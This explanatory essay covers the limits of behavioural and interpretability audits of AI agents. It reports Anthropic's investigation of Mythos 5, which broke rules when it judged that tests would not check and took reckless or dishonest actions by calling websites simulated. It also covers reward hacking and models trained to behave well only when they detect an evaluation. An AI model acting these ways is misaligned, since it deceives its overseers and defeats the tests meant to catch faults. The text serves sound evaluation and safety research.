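Anthropic focused on biased reasoning in its search for a cause in training. It wrote 12 scenarios that provoke such reasoning, ran each one five times per model, and had a language model score the severity of the bias from 1 to 10. Most models before Mythos 5 averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, though Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both averaged below 2. Severity therefore did not decline steadily from one model to the next.

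If reinforcement learning rewarded biased reasoning, such reasoning should become more common during training. A classifier found mild forms of it in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes early in training and 2.0 per cent late in training. In a typical case, the model recognised a rule but broke it, reasoning that the tests would not check for this. The decline counts against a simple reward defect, but Anthropic is unsure how closely the mild forms relate to the incident.

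A more specific lead came from faulty computer-use tasks in which the intended solution was unavailable. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or dishonest actions and justified them by saying that the website was simulated. This happened in about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, concentrated in a subset of tasks. The websites were in fact simulated, as are many training environments, so Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards this conclusion whenever they are uncertain. The assumption that a website is simulated would then work like a proxy that is reliable in training but wrong on the open internet. However, this behaviour also became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on.

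Anthropic also suspects that reward hacking explains much of the difference between models in the sandbox tests. The Hacker-Opus experiment showed that training on exploitable environments can produce severe misconduct, but it did not show that this happened in Mythos 5.

An earlier training comparison could not isolate a cause because it changed two factors at once. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early *alignment environments*, such as tasks where the model meets a legitimate obstacle and is rewarded only for accepting failure. It trained another version without them and added a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. This second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, though within the usual variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the environments a mistake. The penalty may have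 mattered too, since a model that learns to ask fewer questions might also be less inclined to check whether it has permission.

The best evidence comes from a later experiment in which Anthropic returned to a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning and trained a new branch with more alignment environments. The average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2 at the checkpoint and fell to about 2.8 by the end of the new branch. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same checkpoint, scored about 4.1. The comparison appears to rest on one training run per branch, so it can't show how much the difference would vary with the seed.

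The experiment supports using alignment environments as a remedy, but biased reasoning was already present at the checkpoint where the branches split. Anthropic did not find a single root cause. To test whether the faulty computer-use tasks contributed, developers would have to start from a checkpoint before those tasks were introduced, leave them out of one branch, and compare the branches over several seeds.

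## What behavioural tests can and cannot establish

Developers have to decide whether to release an agent even if nobody has found a single cause for its faults, as with Mythos 5. How much behavioural tests can help depends on whether the developers want to show that the agent rarely fails in a known range of situations, that it follows one cue rather than another, or that it will behave well in untested conditions.

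### How often an agent fails

The formula for the size of an audit also gives an upper limit on a failure rate. The 95 per cent upper limit is the failure rate p at which an agent would complete n independent runs without failing only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three. As *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains, if none of n patients suffers a side effect, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. By the same rule, if an agent completes 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.1 per cent.

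When some runs fail, testers can use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. This limit is the rate at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would occur only 5 per cent of the time. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the limit to about 0.16 per cent, and three raise it to about 0.26 per cent. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to policies that a buyer can query but not inspect.

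GS and colleagues count a run as a failure if the agent either misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. If they counted only safety violations, an agent could get a perfect score by ending every episode immediately. They also repeat the tests with different amounts of noise in the agent's observations and actions, to find where the limit on the failure rate stays below what the buyer will tolerate. A tester who checks many noise settings needs a stricter confidence level for each one. If 100 settings all had failure rates just above the tolerated level, up to about five would pass by chance at 95% confidence.

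### What a clean result leaves out

The limit applies only to the distribution that the test runs came from. Suppose an agent misbehaves whenever it meets a particular trigger, which appears in one situation in a million. The probability that 3,000 runs include the trigger at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3000 ≈ 0.3%

The agent would almost certainly pass. The limit is correct, since the agent's failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, but if it handled ten million situations after release, it would meet the trigger about ten times.

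The runs must also be independent. If a tester runs each of 30 scenarios 100 times, and the scenario determines whether the agent fails, the 3,000 runs count as only 30 independent tests. Even if every run is clean, up to 9.5 per cent of such scenarios could still cause a failure. If the judge detects only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for 3,000 independent clean runs doubles to 0.2 per cent.

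*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical certificates for AI agents on multi-step tasks, warns against treating these certificates as unconditional claims of safety. They hold only under assumptions that the audit does not test.

### Getting more evidence from each test

The value of a clean result depends on which failure rates the tester wants to distinguish. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a given failure rate with half that rate, using a benchmark of 520 prompts. A clean result is about 14 times as probable at a rate of 0.5 per cent as at 1 per cent, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05 per cent as at 0.1 per cent.

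Tests designed to provoke a fault can provide much more evidence per run than ordinary benchmarks. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a procedure provokes misconduct 90 per cent of the time in a dangerous model and 10 per cent of the time in an acceptable one. A single run without misconduct is nine times as likely with the acceptable model as with the dangerous one. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent equally well.

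A procedure that provokes biased behaviour in 90 per cent of models with a hidden bias can't distinguish them from models without one if it provokes the same behaviour in 90 per cent of those too. To measure both rates, testers need models whose faults they already know, such as those in AuditBench.

Testers can also learn from harmless answers, by estimating how likely each query was to produce a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this and finds that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. If one query in n has a probability above Q(n), then −log Q(n) shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

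Suppose Q is 10^−6 for one query in 100 and 10^−4 for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, Q will be about 0.2 per cent for one query in 10,000 and 1.7 per cent for one in 100,000. A harmful answer that seemed almost impossible in a small test may therefore become likely after release.

Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution.

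*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts, using 30 per cent of a pool of 7,725 queries to predict risks in the rest. Because both parts came from the same pool, the experiment could not show whether the forecasts stay reliable when users start asking for different things.

### Which cue an agent follows

Testers can often find out from behaviour alone which of several named cues an agent follows. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes *contrastive evaluation*, in which a tester changes one feature of an input and checks whether the output changes. It also mentions a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. Ink and cancer went together in the training photographs, so a tester could not tell from an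 ordinary test score which one the network was using, but could find out by showing it the same lesion with and without ink.

This works for the same reason as a randomised medical trial. The tester decides when the cue appears, so no hidden factor can make the cue and the behaviour occur together. The effect of the cue is

effect = P(action when the tester adds the cue) − P(action when the tester removes it)

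Cues can also work in combination. Imagine a coding agent that might cheat when it sees a grader or when its environment looks simulated. A tester runs each combination 100 times and gets these cheating rates:

| | Looks real | Looks simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No visible grader | 2% | 3% |
| Visible grader | 4% | 38% |

Adding either cue alone changes the rate by only one or two percentage points, which could be chance, but adding both reveals a serious fault. Testing every combination of two cues takes four versions of the test, while ten cues would take 1,024.

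If an edit changes more than one feature of the input, the test can't show which one the agent responded to. For example, replacing a real company's name with an invented one also makes the name less familiar, and the agent may be responding to that. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that many methods for explaining a decision from inputs and outputs fail to identify which features caused it. Asking a language model for its reasons can't replace an experiment, because its explanations often don't match its actual reasoning.

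### Policies that agree on every test

Predicting behaviour in untested conditions is harder because policies can agree on every test and differ elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this formally. Let H be the finite set of situations that the tests can produce, and let π and π′ be two policies for which

π(a | h) = π′(a | h) for every action a and every situation h in H

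If two policies choose actions with the same probabilities in every tested situation, any record of the tests is equally probable under both, so no analysis of the records can tell them apart. Repeating the tests narrows the uncertainty about a failure rate but doesn't help distinguish the policies.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates a limit of behavioural tests with the task of crossing a bridge over lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but after release they are present only half the time. Three different agents all behave safely in the tests. A robust agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails, a fragile agent needs the guardrails to find its way, and a third agent takes the safe route when it sees many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it sees few.

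Removing the guardrails would expose the two unsafe agents, but the new tests would also be finite, and some other feature might distinguish all of them from real use. In *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, UK AISI raises a similar problem by asking whether researchers can train an agent to misbehave only after a certain number of steps, since no test that ends sooner would reveal the fault.

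The theorem assumes that such a pair of policies exists and doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce the harmful one. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when an equivalent prompt did not. This shows that such a policy is possible but doesn't show how common it is. Better evidence that the problem can arise unintentionally includes the agents that differed only in their seeds, and Hacker-Opus, which appeared aligned when it saw no grader.

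An agent can behave differently in use only if something it observes is different. Santos-Grueiro uses this to derive a limit:

V ≤ √(2 · I)

V is the largest amount by which the probability of any set of actions differs between testing and use. I measures how much information the agent's observations give about whether it is being tested or used. If the agent's only clue is a yes-or-no signal that is right 55 per cent of the time, I is about 0.005 and V is at most 0.1. An action that occurs in 2 per cent of tests would then occur in at most 12 per cent of cases in use.

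This is a good reason to make audits realistic, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare triggers. If testing and use differ in only one situation in a million, V must be tiny, but the agent can still misbehave every time that situation occurs.

### Behaviour does not determine a goal

Testers might hope to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour and use that goal to predict what it will do elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even complete knowledge of a policy doesn't determine the goal behind it. They were studying how a machine could infer human preferences, but the basic argument applies to any agent. They describe the agent by a reward function R, representing what it wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour:

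π = p(R)

An observer who knows only an agent's policy π can't work out both its reward function R and the planner p that turns R into π. Any reward function is consistent with π, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π.

An agent that always runs right may be a good planner that wants to go right. Or it may want to go left but always choose the worst action for achieving that goal. It may also run right regardless of what it wants. Most people would choose the first explanation, and an obvious way to justify that choice is to prefer the simplest explanation.

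Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity isn't enough to choose between explanations of an agent's behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A short program can turn any policy into a planner that ignores its reward, so this explanation is about as simple as any can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little length. To choose between explanations, an observer has to assume something about how the agent plans.

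They also argue that a sensible account of human preferences would be more complex than these strange explanations, but the argument relies on the complexity of human biases and may not hold for a small trained agent. Scores based on a reasonable assumption can work well, as Brown and Young's object scores did for unseen pairs, but they can still fail for a kind of object or situation that was not tested.

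### Proofs about small networks

*Formal verification* can cover situations that nobody has tested, because it proves that a property holds for a whole range of inputs. Take a tiny network that decides whether the figure in the coin game jumps when a pit is d squares away. The figure jumps if this score is positive:

score = 2 · max(0, 1.5 − d) − max(0, d − 0.5)

For every distance from 0 to 1, the first term is at least 1 and the second subtracts at most 0.5, so the score is at least 0.5. This proves that the figure jumps from every position in this range, even though no number of individual tests could check them all.

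To prove something about a whole episode, the verifier also needs an exact description of how the game responds to each action. *Reachability analysis* calculates which situations the agent could reach and checks that none is unsafe. A *barrier certificate* is a function that is negative at every permitted start, positive in every unsafe situation, and never increases as the agent acts. If such a function exists, the agent can't get from a permitted start to an unsafe situation. GS and colleagues point out that these methods typically require examining the policy's internal structure or constructing a mathematical certificate, which a buyer who can only send queries often cannot do.

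Proofs become much harder as networks grow. Each unit of the form max(0, x) is either on or off, and an exact method must check every combination in the worst case. Two units have four combinations, and 300 have about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers can often rule out many combinations at once, or calculate ranges as in the example above. But in deep networks, these ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until they are too wide to prove anything useful.

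Large language models are hard to verify formally, partly because they have billions of parameters. Their environment may include people and the internet, which nobody can describe exactly. Verification also requires a precise definition of the property being checked, and nobody has a formula that separates deceptive text from honest text. Even a valid proof covers only the property it states. Proving that the coin-game agent never falls into a pit would not show that it collects the coins.

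### Bounded claims from behaviour alone

Proofs are infeasible for large models, and researchers disagree about what other evidence an audit needs. Behavioural tests may be enough for some decisions. For example, a telecoms company that buys a policy for tilting antennas needs to know how often the policy will fail under the conditions in its own network, but it doesn't need to know the policy's goal. GS and colleagues designed their method for such buyers, whose suppliers often keep the policy's neural network secret.

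*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that *black-box access*, which lets auditors see only a system's outputs, is the minimum for an informative audit. It works with any kind of AI system and lets auditors observe the system's own behaviour instead of relying on a theory about it. It also avoids some of the risks of giving outsiders the network itself.

Casper and colleagues object that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The 0.1 per cent limit, for example, depends on the assumption that future situations resemble the tests. An agent that recognises tests can violate this assumption even if its tasks stay the same.

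Supporters of behavioural testing can reply that engineers often rely on such assumptions and can monitor some of them. The telecoms company can check whether noise in its network stays within the tested range, and switch to an older controller if it doesn't. This reply is convincing for an antenna whose inputs are a few measured quantities, but less so for a language-model agent, because nobody can specify in advance everything its users might write.

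### Access to the network and its history

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need *white-box access*, which includes the network's weights and activations. They also want auditors to see the training data, code and internal test results. Even without fully understanding the network, auditors with the weights can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make it misbehave, or train it further to see whether dangerous abilities return.

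Auditors can also change the agent's activations directly, which may expose a hidden behaviour even if nobody has found an input that triggers it. This might reveal a fault that occurs once in a million runs, which 3,000 random runs would almost certainly miss. Auditors would still have to check whether a real input could produce the same behaviour.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that testers can discover a jailbreak, an input that gets round a model's safeguards, only by trying it. He suggests that looking inside the model might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically.

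Internal evidence might also help show that a model lacks a fault. Casper and colleagues consider an auditor who wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. Behavioural tests can only add examples in which it doesn't. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal. But a classifier may fail because it is too simple, even though the model can use the information.

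The main difficulty with explaining a network is that the explanation also has to be validated against behaviour. The researchers who studied a Sokoban agent confirmed that they had found its plans by editing them and watching what the agent did. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, likewise wants researchers to test their methods on measurable tasks connected to safety. If behavioural tests can't establish what an agent will do in new conditions, they can't fully validate an explanation of its behaviour in those conditions either.

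Supporters of internal access can reply that a good explanation predicts results beyond the tests that produced it, as the explanation of the Sokoban network did for larger boards. But even with such an explanation, the researchers could still have missed another mechanism.

Access to the training history is also useful to auditors who have no theory of how the network works. The teams that succeeded in the blind audit had the training data as well as the weights. Developers may worry that such access would leak trade secrets, so Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work through a restricted interface or on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs more than 300 inspectors to inspect nuclear facilities on site.

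### Combining imperfect methods

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in the 2025 post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that neither behavioural tests nor current interpretability methods are likely to provide highly reliable safeguards for AI systems far more capable than people. He recommends combining the two and accepting that the combination will still miss some faults.

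If behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of dangerous models and inspection misses 50 per cent, using both would miss 10 per cent, provided that their errors are independent. If inspection misses every model that the tests miss, adding it brings no improvement. Combining methods is therefore most useful when they fail for different reasons. However, it can also produce more false alarms. If each method wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe models, and these errors are independent too, using both would flag almost 10 per cent.

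Interpretability tools make errors, as behavioural tests do. Researchers usually have no independent record of what a model is "thinking" to check an explanation against, and they can't easily prove that a deceptive mechanism is absent. A common argument for trusting interpretability more is that a deceptive model could tell its testers what they want to hear much more easily than it could disguise its internal computations. Nanda used to agree, but he now thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability.

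One reader of the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could avoid this last problem by running only that part, leaving out any deception the rest might contain. Another reader agreed in principle but doubted this was achievable, because no explanation they knew of accounted for more than roughly 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of a model it was meant to explain. Nanda is not certain that interpretability will remain unreliable. He thinks that a change in how developers train models, or large numbers of AI systems doing the research, could lead to methods he can't foresee.
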